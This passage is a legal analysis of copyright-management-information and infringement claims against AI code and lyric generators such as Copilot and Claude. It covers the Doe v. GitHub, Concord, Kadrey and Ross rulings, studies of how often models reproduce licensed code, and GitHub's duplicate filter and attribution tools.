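*Concord v. Anthropic* shows what kind of allegation can save a CMI claim from dismissal. Music publishers sued Anthropic over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their CMI claim in March 2025 but let them amend it. The publishers then alleged that Anthropic had compared two extraction tools and chosen the one that discarded more of the copyright notices. Lee allowed the amended claim to proceed in October 2025. It described a deliberate choice about existing copies, while the *Doe* programmers' account of Copilot's output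 did not.

### Why a fair use ruling can end the claim

The writers who sued in *Kadrey v. Meta* got further with the input theory but still lost. They alleged that Meta had stripped CMI from books before using them to train its Llama models. In March 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim proceed, finding it reasonable to infer that Meta wanted to stop Llama from revealing its sources. In June he ruled that the training was fair use, which is copying the law allows without the owner's consent. Two days later he ruled for Meta on the CMI claim as well.

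The second ruling follows from the statutory wording. Section 1202(b) requires a link to "an infringement", and section 107 of the Copyright Act provides that fair use is not an infringement. If the only copying Meta could have wanted to hide was lawful, there was no infringement to conceal, whatever other reasons Meta might have had for hiding it. Higginson notes that the trial judge in the Fifth Circuit case reasoned similarly about one group of claims, concluding that without infringement there could be no unauthorized use of CMI.

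This defense covers only the copying a court has found to be fair. Chhabria emphasized that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and presented too little evidence, so other plaintiffs may do better. Even if training is fair use, a generator's later verbatim output of 40 lines of someone's code may infringe, or lead the user to infringe. The code's author could try to connect the stripped header to that later infringement, but would have to answer the objection that the generator would have left the header out anyway.

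### A coding agent that copies from an open file

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a date converter. The agent searches the repositories available to it and reads the entire MIT-licensed file, including the header. It then writes the same 40 lines into the programmer's project without the header. The case before the Ninth Circuit did not involve facts like these, so the conclusions below are inferences from the court's reasoning.

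Miller describes Codex as a tool that "works autonomously to draft code" but treats it as equivalent to Copilot in every respect relevant to the case. However, the panel relied on the complaint's account of how both tools generate code. An agent that opens a file differs on the point that decided the appeal, because it starts with an existing copy that carries the notice.

The claim is clearest when an agent copies the whole file into the project with one command and deletes the header with another, because it has removed CMI from a copy, just as a person with a text editor would. The claim is harder to make when the agent reads the file and then writes the function into a new one. The company could argue that the original file still has its header, the new file never had one, and the agent predicted each token as Copilot does.

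That defense would probably fail if the two functions match closely. In *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* (2011), a radio station had posted a scan of a magazine photograph with the photographer's printed credit cut off. The magazine kept its credit, and the scan was a new copy, but the Third Circuit still held that the credit was CMI and revived the photographer's claim. An agent that reproduces a function from an open file without the file's header is doing much the same with text. Bersh's reading would make the case easier still, since her note describes the section as requiring that CMI be copied along with the work. The Ninth Circuit's test is narrower, so the author should plead that the agent opened the file and left out its header, not just that the result lacks a notice.

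| What the tool does | Existing copy with the header | Likely answer on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the function from learned patterns | None that the tool opens | No removal, as in *Doe v. GitHub* |
| Copies the file, then deletes the header | The copied file | Removal |
| Reads the file, then writes out the function without the header | The text the agent has read | Probably removal, if the match is close |
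| Reads the file, then writes different code for the same job | The text the agent has read | Probably no removal |
| Installs the author's package unchanged | The installed package | No removal |

Agents also leave better evidence. Many log the files they open and the commands they run, so an author may not need to infer copying from a misspelled comment. The log could show that the agent read the function with its header and then reproduced it without the header.

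It is less clear who would be liable. A programmer who tells the agent to drop the header has removed it intentionally, and perhaps a company that instructs its agent to omit comments from copied code has too. Intent is harder to prove if the agent only sometimes drops headers. Particle Media, the defendant in the Fifth Circuit case, blamed a glitch for displaying articles under its own web addresses, and Higginson told the trial court to focus on whether any removal was intentional. A company might also know in general that its agent loses notices without having reason to expect infringement, which the plaintiffs in *Stevens* failed to show the defendant had. Test results showing that the agent regularly copied licensed functions into commercial products would help to prove it.

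### Anthropic's use of the decision

Anthropic cited *Doe v. GitHub* in the Concord case on 17 September 2026, one day after the ruling. It told Judge Lee that the decision bore on the publishers' DMCA claim and offered to file a short supplemental brief, according to *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright suits. Both sides had already asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The publishers wanted Lee to find that Anthropic had infringed 499 lyrics through training and output, and that the copying was not fair use.

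The decision helps Anthropic against the argument that Claude violates section 1202(b) merely by producing lyrics without a songwriter's name. It helps much less against the allegation about the extraction tools, because the publishers say Anthropic removed notices from existing copies, which is what Miller found missing in *Doe*.

Lee may not need to resolve that point. At a hearing on 21 October, she appeared open to the defense that training on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. If she accepts that defense, she could follow *Kadrey* and reject the CMI claim about training because fair use is not infringement. But at another hearing on 30 October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't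 Get An Answer'*. No ruling on the motions had been reported by 5 December.

Anthropic has made the same argument against another music company, BMG. In a motion filed on 13 October, it cited the GitHub ruling and asked Lee to dismiss BMG's DMCA claim. She is due to hear the motion on 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

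A second suit by the Concord publishers is harder to interpret. Anthropic moved in August to dismiss the publishers' output and CMI claims, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). On 4 November a California federal judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed them to be amended. The summary in Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* describes claims about copying lyrics and does not mention notices, so it does not show that the judge relied on *Doe v. GitHub*.

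### Whether the appeals courts disagree

The three federal circuits that ruled on CMI in 2026 mostly answered different legal questions, so their rulings largely do not conflict.

In *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a photographer sued a stock-image company whose system strips metadata from uploaded pictures. The Second Circuit ruled for Shutterstock on the CMI claims because he had not shown that it acted with the required knowledge. The reasoning is close to that in *Stevens* and consistent with *Doe v. GitHub*, where the claim failed earlier because the court found no removal. Claims based on the input theory could fail for the same reason as McGucken's, since a routine process that strips every file alike may be little evidence of what the company expected to result.

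The Fifth Circuit case came three weeks before the GitHub ruling. Emmerich, a publisher of local newspapers, claimed that the NewsBreak app had removed CMI by showing its articles under NewsBreak's web addresses instead of Emmerich's. Higginson held that a web address could count as CMI if it clearly conveyed the required information, though he called this "a high bar". He left open whether removing such an address violates section 1202(b) and sent the case back for more facts. The Fifth Circuit had held in 2020 that altering a filename that qualifies as CMI is an unauthorized alteration, but that case involved existing files, so it also fits the Ninth Circuit's rule.

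The Second Circuit's decision in *Raw Story* comes closest to disagreeing with the Ninth Circuit's, on standing. The Second Circuit found an injury in the copying that accompanied the removal, while the Ninth Circuit found one in the risk that Copilot would reproduce the programmers' code. Both courts found standing, and neither rejected the other's basis for it. The Second Circuit has not ruled on whether output without a notice can violate the section, and the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on whether removing notices from training files can. A conflict could develop if a New York court holds a company liable for distributing model output after removing notices from the source files, and a California court treats the same output as new work that never had a notice.

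### Rehearing and Supreme Court review

As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports that the programmers had asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case or the Supreme Court to review it. The ordinary deadline for a rehearing petition was 30 September, 14 days after the judgment. The programmers have until 15 December, 90 days after the judgment, to petition the Supreme Court, or longer if they obtain an extension or filed a timely rehearing petition.

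Supreme Court review is less likely because the circuits do not clearly conflict and the case is still at an early stage, with the contract claims pending before Tigar. The programmers could petition on the DMCA question after a final judgment. Reviving the input theory would be harder, because the Supreme Court seldom takes up an argument the lower court declined to consider. A different author could raise the input theory in a new suit, generally within three years of the claim arising. That limit is a problem for a challenge to the first Codex model, which OpenAI released in 2021, but not for a suit against a company that strips headers from files for a new model today.

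## How often code generators reproduce licensed code

To win any claim over a generator's output, an author has to prove that the tool reproduced the author's code. The *Doe* programmers had no example of Copilot returning their own work until they tested the tool for their amended complaint. Their tests and several published studies indicate that generators reproduce licensed code in a small share of outputs. It is much less clear from these results how often generators reproduce a particular author's code.

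### What the programmers typed and what Copilot returned

The programmers suing GitHub gave Copilot the opening of one of their own files and recorded how it continued. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2024) reports results for three of the five plaintiffs. The code is blacked out in the public copy to protect their anonymity, so outsiders have to rely on the two sides' descriptions.

Doe 2 had published code under the GPL. When Copilot was given the first few lines of that code, including the function's name, it continued with what the programmers called an "essentially verbatim" copy. The copy differed from the original only cosmetically, and the programmers alleged that Doe 2's arrangement of the code appeared in just one place on GitHub.

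The test with Doe 1's MIT-licensed file needed a much longer prompt. According to the *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the original was 54 lines of repetitive instructions. The programmers typed 22 of them, and Copilot returned 18 lines in place of the remaining 32. The programmers conceded that the output was not an exact match and contained mistakes Copilot had introduced. But Copilot had reproduced Doe 1's comments almost word for word, and comments are good evidence of copying because their wording doesn't affect how the program runs.

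Doe 5's code consisted of two files of software tests, also under the MIT License. For each file, the programmers typed the first test in full and then the name of the second. Copilot returned the second test with a small variation for one file and verbatim for the other. When the programmers accepted the verbatim test and typed the name of the third, Copilot returned that one too, with only the line breaks changed.

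Doe 2's result is the most persuasive of these because a short prompt produced a long match with code that supposedly existed nowhere else. Doe 5's results are harder to assess because tests in one file often follow a pattern, and a model that has just read the first test may be able to work out the second without having memorized it. The same doubt applies to Doe 1's repetitive instructions, but less to the comments.

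GitHub and Microsoft described the same outputs as short variations that the programmers could "coax" from Copilot only by typing their own code "character-for-character". They argued that nobody who already had the file would do that, and that the programmers had not alleged that any real user had. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Tigar answered that an injury can count even if the plaintiff set out to incur it. He compared the programmers to the "testers" in civil rights cases, who approach landlords to find out whether they discriminate. The three programmers with examples could therefore seek damages, while Does 3 and 4, who had no examples, could seek only an injunction.

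The companies' objection is stronger as an argument about frequency. The programmers themselves cited a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which found that models emit more memorized text when the prompt contains more of the original. A 22-line prompt is therefore close to the best case for reproduction. The ordinary user most likely to supply one is editing a copy of the same project and probably already has its license.

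A more convincing test would start from what a stranger might type, such as the function's name and a one-line description. The author would repeat the test many times, report the failures along with the matches, and look for a detail that another programmer would have no reason to invent. The programmers also pointed to matches others had found. Copilot had reproduced well-known GPL code from the video game Quake III, and code whose license allowed its use only in free games. Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M, had published several examples of Copilot returning his code without the license.

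Even a good test leaves questions that only the companies can answer. Open-source developers revise their files, and the plaintiffs in Doe v. GitHub complained that only the defendants knew when they had collected the code, and therefore which version they had trained the model on.

### What the studies measured

The earliest published figure comes from GitHub's internal research, which found that "about 1% of the time" a suggestion may contain a snippet longer than about 150 characters that matches the training data. GitHub and Microsoft later pointed out that the other 99% either match nothing or match only in very small snippets. The figure therefore excludes short copies, as well as longer copies with edits that break up the matching text.

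Academic researchers have mostly used looser measures of similarity. *CodeIPPrompt*, a 2023 benchmark that drew on more than four million licensed repositories, used function signatures (the line that gives a function's name and inputs) and their accompanying comments as prompts. It collected ten answers to each prompt, kept the one most similar to the original, and counted similarity scores above 0.5 as potential violations. It found potential violations in every model tested, including commercial products.

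*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter standard, "striking similarity", meant to ensure that a match indicated copying rather than independent creation. Of the 14 models tested, even the best produced strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models could not supply the correct license information for such code, and they did worst with copyleft code.

| Measurement | Prompt | What counts as a match | Result |
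|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's internal research | Ordinary use of Copilot | More than about 150 characters matching the training data | About 1% of suggestions |
| *CodeIPPrompt* | Signatures and comments from licensed code | Similarity score above 0.5 | Potential violations in every model |
| *LiCoEval* | Benchmark coding tasks | Similarity too great for independent creation | 0.88% to 2.01% for the best models |
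| The *Doe* tests | The opening of the plaintiffs' own files | The programmers' own comparison | Examples for three of five plaintiffs; no rate |

GitHub's 1% and LiCoEval's 0.88% to 2.01% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean they confirm each other. GitHub counted matches across whatever its users were writing, much of it new. A benchmark prompts the model for code that already exists, which gives it more opportunity to reproduce that code. The counting method can matter as much as the prompts. *CodeIPPrompt* reports the probability that a batch of 50 sampled answers includes at least one above the threshold. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of crossing it, the same model would have a rate of 1% per answer and about 40% per batch (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395).

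The result also depends on which code researchers search, because they cannot find a match with a file they don't have. Goñi (2025), in *LLM Generated Code and Open Source License Compliance*, considered LiCoEval's findings limited in scope, partly for this reason, and compared model outputs with a wider range of open-source code. According to the OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025), Goñi used SCANOSS, a platform for detecting similar source code. A wider search can only add matches, but some will be boilerplate that many authors have written independently.

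All these rates come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are poor estimates for the tools of late 2026. It isn't clear whether the rate has risen or fallen. The programmers told the Ninth Circuit in *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) that studies show verbatim reproduction "increasing over time", but the study they relied on does not quite support that. In it, Carlini and colleagues found that memorization grows with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage appears in the training data. Larger models and longer prompts would raise the rate, while removing duplicate files before training or filtering the output would lower it.

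### From a match rate to one author's chance

A 1% rate can produce a huge total. In their reply brief, the programmers multiplied it by Copilot's reported traffic in 2025:

1. Copilot processes 400 million queries a day.
2. If 1% of them produce a match, that makes 4 million matches a day.
3. Over 365 days, that makes 1.46 billion matches a year.

The 1% rate and the traffic figure are poorly matched, because the rate comes from Copilot's early years and the traffic from 2025, when the tool ran on different models. A query also may not produce a suggestion that anyone sees or accepts. In their complaint, the programmers had instead assumed that 1% of Copilot's 1.2 million users had each received one licensed output. That gave 12,000 license breaches, which they called an extreme underestimate. The two totals are so far apart mainly because one is based on 1% of users and the other on 1%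 of queries.

Even if the total of 1.46 billion matches a year is right, the date converter's author can't tell from it how many are with the date converter. GitHub hosted about 630 million projects in 2025. If each match were equally likely to be with any project, a project would average about 2.3 matches a year, and the author would have a 90% chance of at least one. If instead 99.9% of the matches were with famous or heavily copied code, the remaining 1.46 million, spread over roughly the same number of projects, would average 0.0023 per project per year, or one match about every 430 years for an ordinary author.

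Both distributions are consistent with a 1% match rate. The uneven one is probably closer to the truth, because models are more likely to memorize repeated code and programmers ask for common things far more often than obscure ones. GitHub and Microsoft made this argument on appeal, writing that the research did not mean every file had a 1% chance of appearing and that the matches were typically with "well-known code" that many developers had reused. The plaintiffs answered that models also memorize rare text, and Doe 2's result supports them if the code really existed in only one place.

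This mattered in court because the programmers had dropped their request for damages under section 1202 by the time of the appeal. An injunction prevents future harm, so they needed a real risk that Copilot would reproduce their own code again. Miller found that they had plausibly alleged one, but at that stage the court had to accept their factual allegations as true. At trial, an author would need evidence about the particular code. The tool's logs would be better evidence than any average because they could show how often users received a passage from the date converter, which outside tests cannot measure.

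### How the duplicate filter works

In July 2022, after public criticism, GitHub gave Copilot's users a setting called "Suggestions matching public code". The programmers quoted GitHub's documentation in January 2024, when the filter worked as follows:

1. Copilot generates a suggestion.
2. Before displaying it, the filter takes the suggestion together with the code around it, a stretch of about 150 characters.
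3. The filter compares that stretch with public code on GitHub.
4. If it finds "a match, or a near match" and the user has chosen to block matches, Copilot does not show the suggestion. If the user has chosen to allow them, the suggestion appears.

A stretch of 150 characters is only a few lines of code, so the 40-line verbatim date converter is long enough for the filter to catch. For shorter suggestions, a match depends on the surrounding code. If a programmer has already typed most of a known function, the last line may complete a match, but the same line in the middle of new code probably would not, even if the model had memorized it.

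The renamed version of the date converter might pass GitHub's filter. The programmers called the filter "essentially worthless" for protecting their rights, saying it checks only for verbatim excerpts. GitHub's phrase "near match" suggests some tolerance, but the documentation the programmers quoted does not specify how much. If the filter allows for differences in spacing but not in names, renaming a variable that occurs on every line would leave no matching stretch of 150 characters. The filter would also pass the rewritten version, but that is not a defect because the license probably imposes no duty in that case.

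The filter can detect only copies of code it has on file, which may not include code on other hosts, code in textbooks, or projects that their authors deleted from GitHub after OpenAI had trained on them. Blocking a suggestion also doesn't credit the author, because it keeps the copy from the user without telling them that the original exists.

The programmers argued that GitHub would not have built the filter setting unless Copilot emitted copies, and that GitHub gave users a choice but gave the code's authors none. GitHub and Microsoft replied that the filter makes an already unlikely output less likely. That is a fair point about frequency, but a company that can detect matching suggestions and lets customers choose to receive them anyway will find it hard to deny knowing that its tool produced them.

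### How code referencing works

GitHub added a feature called code referencing for users who allow matches. When a user accepts a suggestion that matches public code, Copilot can link to a page with details of the matching code and any license GitHub has identified for the repository containing it. GitHub's documentation told users that they "can decide how to proceed".

With the date converter, the programmer accepts the 40 lines, follows the link, sees that the repository uses the MIT License, and copies the notice into the new file, which satisfies the license. But by then the code is already in the project without its header, and a programmer in a hurry can ignore the link. Nothing in the documentation that the programmers quoted describes Copilot adding a header.

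The feature relies on finding a match, so it is likely to miss short snippets, heavily renamed code and code that isn't on GitHub, as the filter does. It also identifies the repository's license, which may differ from the file's. If someone had copied the MIT-licensed date converter into a GPL project, a match there could lead the user to the wrong license terms and author.

### Whether a tool could attribute code automatically

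The simplest approach is to have the model write the notice. Early versions of Copilot sometimes produced license text and copyright notices, but the programmers acknowledged that these were not always accurate. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the models they tested. A model predicts a notice the same way it predicts code, so the notice may look plausible but name the wrong person.

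Searching for matches after the model has written the code is more reliable, because it compares the output with real files. Code referencing does this with GitHub's own collection. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a research tool that does it with the open web. After a programmer asks Copilot's chat for code, the tool has a language model search the web for pages with similar code. It discards links whose code is not close enough, using text similarity and clone detection, which can find copied code even after someone has edited it. It then looks for license information at the remaining links. Its developers called the results promising but found that language models do not always provide relevant links, and they claim only to identify the code's "likely" origin.

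CodeGenLink searches the web, so it works even when a model's developer keeps the training data secret. The developer could do better by searching the training data itself, which would include files that have since disappeared from the web. Even that search would not prove which file caused the output, because the model keeps no record of it. But an attribution tool does not need to identify that file, because the MIT License requires a notice on a copy, and a sufficiently close match is good evidence that the output is one.

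Deciding whose notice to add is harder. If 300 repositories contain the date converter, some will have kept the MIT header, some will have dropped it, and some may have put the function under another license. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, lists near-identical code under different licenses as an open research problem. License-detection software also makes mistakes, rejecting code that a developer may use and accepting code that a developer meant to exclude. A tool could choose the oldest copy, but repository dates show when someone uploaded the code, which may be long after its author wrote it.

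Developers of code generators could avoid part of the problem by training only on permissively licensed code. The BigCode project built such a dataset, The Stack, by filtering more than 102 terabytes of raw code down to 6.4 terabytes. This reduces the risk that a model will reproduce GPL code in a closed-source product, but it does little for attribution because permissive licenses still require notices.

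Automatic attribution is feasible for long, nearly exact matches with code whose origin is clear. By January 2024, Copilot could already detect a match, find a repository and report its license, so placing the notice in the user's file would be a modest further step. Attribution should be even easier when a coding agent copies from a file it has opened, because the file's location and header are already available to it. For renamed or partly rewritten code, a tool needs a threshold for how similar a match must be. Raising that threshold to avoid crediting authors for code that anyone might have written also causes the tool to miss more copies.

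## Copyright infringement: the license as a condition of permission

An author whose code appears in a generator's output can also sue for copyright infringement, the claim the *Doe* programmers left out. The argument is that an open-source license permits copying only with the notices, so someone who copies the code without them has no permission. The author doesn't have to show that anyone removed a notice, which is where the section 1202(b) claim failed, or that the copyist meant any harm, because people can infringe a copyright by accident.

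The plaintiffs had practical reasons to avoid this claim in a class action. Few open-source authors have registered their copyrights, and the companies would have argued that training is fair use. A court would also have to compare each author's code with a particular output, so the claim suits a single author with a good example better than a class of millions.

### Conditions and covenants

The infringement claim works only if the attribution requirement is a condition, meaning a term on which the permission to copy depends. If the requirement is a covenant, meaning a separate promise, someone who breaks it still had permission to copy and has only breached a contract.

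The leading case on this point concerned JMRI, an open-source project managed by Robert Jacobsen that makes software for controlling model railroads. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of JMRI's files into a commercial product. JMRI used the Artistic License, whose conditions included keeping the authors' names and JMRI's copyright notices, according to IT World Canada's *US appeals court confirms that conditions of a liberal FLOSS license*. Stanford CIS (2008) recounts that Katzer had not included the licensing information or described how the files had changed.

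The federal trial court in San Francisco refused to order Katzer to stop. It considered the license so broad that breaking its terms could only be a breach of contract, and courts do not presume that a breach of contract causes irreparable harm. Jacobsen appealed to the Federal Circuit, which had jurisdiction because the suit included patent claims. The appeals court set the ruling aside in August 2008. The license's stated purpose was to set out "the conditions under which a Package may be copied", and it granted rights "provided that" users met them. Filewrapper, a patent-law blog, notes that California contract law treats "provided that" as conditional language. The appeals court also recognized that authors who charge nothing can benefit economically from their licenses, for example through reputation and wider use.

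After Jacobsen's victory, the trial court again refused an injunction in 2009, this time because he had not shown enough actual harm. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

Two years after *Jacobsen*, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010) limited which license violations count as copyright infringement. MDY sold Glider, a bot that played World of Warcraft for users while they were away. Blizzard, which made the game, banned bots in its terms of use and argued that Glider's users were infringing its copyright. The court disagreed because a licensee infringes only by exceeding the license "in a manner that implicates one of the licensor's exclusive statutory rights" (quoted in Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants*, 2011). Those rights include copying, adapting and distributing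 the work. Glider's users did not alter or copy the software by running the bot, so the ban was a covenant rather than a condition. Mondaq's *Appeals Court World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe* gives examples of both: a restriction on distributing copies is a condition, and a ban on harassing other players is a covenant.

An attribution requirement passes this test more easily than a ban on bots, because people break it by copying or distributing code. The test concerns what the licensee did, and a licensee who omits the attribution has made or distributed a copy on terms the owner had not allowed. A defendant could object that US law gives programmers no exclusive right to have their names on their work, but the right at issue is the owner's right to control copying and distribution. *Jacobsen* supports the same conclusion, although a Federal Circuit decision on copyright does not bind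 the Ninth Circuit.

The wording of the common licenses also supports reading their terms as conditions. The MIT License grants its permissions "subject to the following conditions", while the BSD, Apache and GPL licenses use "provided that". The GPL also ends a violator's permission, but version 3 restores it for a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of the owner's notice.

### Proving that an output infringes

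Against a generator's output, the argument runs as follows:

1. The author owns a valid copyright in the code and has registered it.
2. The output came from the author's code and was not created independently.
3. The output is substantially similar to the parts of the code that copyright protects.
4. The license allowed the copy only with a notice, and the notice is missing.
5. The copy therefore had no permission, and it infringes unless fair use or another defense applies.

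Ownership is often less clear than the header suggests. An employer usually owns code that an employee writes as part of the job. In a project with many contributors, each normally owns what they wrote unless they have signed it over, so a library's founder may be unable to sue over a function that a volunteer wrote.

An author without direct evidence of copying can prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the code and that the two versions share details unlikely to arise by chance. Access should be easy to show if the company trained its model on all public GitHub repositories. The company could answer that the model generated the same code from general patterns, which is plausible for a one-line test of whether a number is even but not for a misspelled comment. Lack of intent to copy would not help the company. In 1976 a federal court in New York held George Harrison liable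 for unconsciously copying the song "He's So Fine", and a model's reproduction of memorized code is similar.

Similarity is the hardest part for code, because copyright does not protect ideas, methods or facts. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit set out a procedure that many courts have since used in some form. The court breaks the plaintiff's program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines. It then filters out whatever copyright does not protect, such as steps that efficiency dictates, features that other software or hardware requires, and material in the public domain. This step includes a rule called merger, under which copyright does not protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea. Finally, the court compares what is left with the defendant's program.

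The 40-line date converter might divide up like this:

| Part of the function | Lines | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Name and inputs | 2 | Filtered out as short and functional |
| Month lengths and the leap-year rule | 10 | Filtered out as facts and a standard method |
| Checks that the date format requires | 8 | Filtered out as dictated by an outside standard |
| The author's arrangement of the remaining steps | 14 | Protected if other arrangements were practical |
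| Comments and error messages | 6 | Protected unless they are stock phrases |

**Verbatim output** reproduces all 20 lines that survive the filtering, so the author has a good claim. The claim is less certain if the function belongs to a 10,000-line library, because those lines are only 0.2% of the work. But copying a small amount can still infringe. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found that Google infringed by copying rangeCheck, a nine-line function from a file of more than 3,000 lines, and the Federal Circuit upheld that finding in 2014.

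If the output renames the variables but keeps the arrangement, comments and error messages, the claim is still fairly strong. However, when there are only a few sensible ways to write something, the Ninth Circuit gives it "thin" protection, which covers only virtually identical copies. If the court found that most date converters have to follow the same steps, the new names might be enough to defeat the claim.

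**Rewritten output** does the same job with different code. Filtering leaves no protected material in common, so the author has no claim, unless the output closely follows the original's detailed structure in places where the programmer could have chosen a different one.

The author could therefore win an infringement claim over two outputs for which the Ninth Circuit has rejected the notice-removal claim. The author must still show that the copying violated the particular license. Under BSD, Apache or the GPL, this is easiest to show when a company has shipped the code in a product.

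### Registration, damages and the time limit

An author must register a US work before suing for infringement. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Copyright Office must have acted on the application before the author can sue. An author can still register after discovering the copy. Foreign works are exempt, but a foreign programmer's code could count as a US work if putting it online publishes it in every country at once. Courts have disagreed about whether it does.

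Late registration mainly reduces the money an author can recover. Statutory damages and attorney's fees are available only if the author registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing the work. Suppose the author publishes the date converter on 1 March 2025, finds a copy in a commercial product in June 2026, and registers it in July. The suit can go ahead, but the author can recover only actual losses and the defendant's profits from the copying. Losses are hard to prove for code that anyone may use for free, and one function accounts for very little of a large product's profit, so the award could easily be smaller than the author's legal fees.

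The author usually can't fix this by registering and waiting for the same company to make another copy, either. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit treated a series of similar infringements by one defendant as having begun with the first. Registering now would still allow the author to seek statutory damages from a company that starts copying later.

The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal in the Copyright Office, offers a cheaper route. It can award up to $7,500 in statutory damages for a work that its owner registered late, and it accepts claims while an application is pending. But a defendant can opt out, and a large AI company has little reason to let an unfamiliar tribunal decide a question that could affect millions of outputs.

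The three-year limit on section 1202 claims also applies to infringement claims, and many courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have. Each new infringing copy starts its own period, so an author who is too late to challenge the training of the first Codex model could still sue over an output from last month.

### Fair use and training

Fair use could defeat an infringement claim based on training, even though training requires copying whole files and so seems easier to prove as infringement than an occasional output. Someone whose copying is fair use needs no license, and so cannot infringe by ignoring a license's conditions. The GPL itself acknowledges users' fair use rights.

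Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the original's market or value. The first factor includes whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose. By late 2026, three rulings had applied these factors to AI training in detail.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if it had. He did not excuse Anthropic's use of pirate sites to build a permanent library. Anthropic settled the claims over those pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement covered only books whose copyright owners had registered them in time, a requirement that would exclude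 most open-source code.

Two days later, Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it never reproduced their books, and that training without permission would often be unlawful for that reason. The plaintiffs had failed to prove this harm. Thirteen authors have since asked Chhabria to let them appeal, citing divergent rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

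The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 29 September 2026, in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos and based many of their questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

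Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The court replied that both companies used them to help researchers find law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. Ross also relied on two software cases. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit allowed a company to copy game code to learn how to make compatible games, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse parts of the Java programming interface. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit read these cases as allowing copying that was necessary to reach functional elements. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions but used headnotes because they were quicker, and the court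 wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

| Ruling | Copied material | Result | Main obstacle to applying it to free code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* (2025) | Books, to train Claude | Training fair, pirated library not | Public code is rarely pirated, and outputs were not at issue |
| *Kadrey* (2025) | Books, to train Llama | Fair on the evidence presented | Market harm is harder to show for code with no price |
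| *Ross* (2026) | Headnotes, to train a rival search engine | Not fair | The product was a direct rival and generated no text |

*Ross* is the most useful of the three for open-source authors, but they cannot rely on it without more evidence. Ross had advertised its product as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms switched. A code generator does many things besides replacing date converters. Its developer can also argue necessity more strongly than Ross could, since a model can hardly learn how programmers write code without training on code. An open-source author would answer that a programmer who gets a converter from Copilot does not need to install the original, and that both products exist to supply working code.

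Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's AI was not generative and that headnotes involve relatively little creativity. The court also stressed that the AI was not generative, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan sees a threat to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's handling of both merger and fair use. The merger point matters to programmers because a court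 that readily finds originality in a short summary of a legal rule may also find it in a short function.

The ruling may not be final, because Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Even if the ruling stands, it does not bind courts in California, where GitHub and OpenAI are based.

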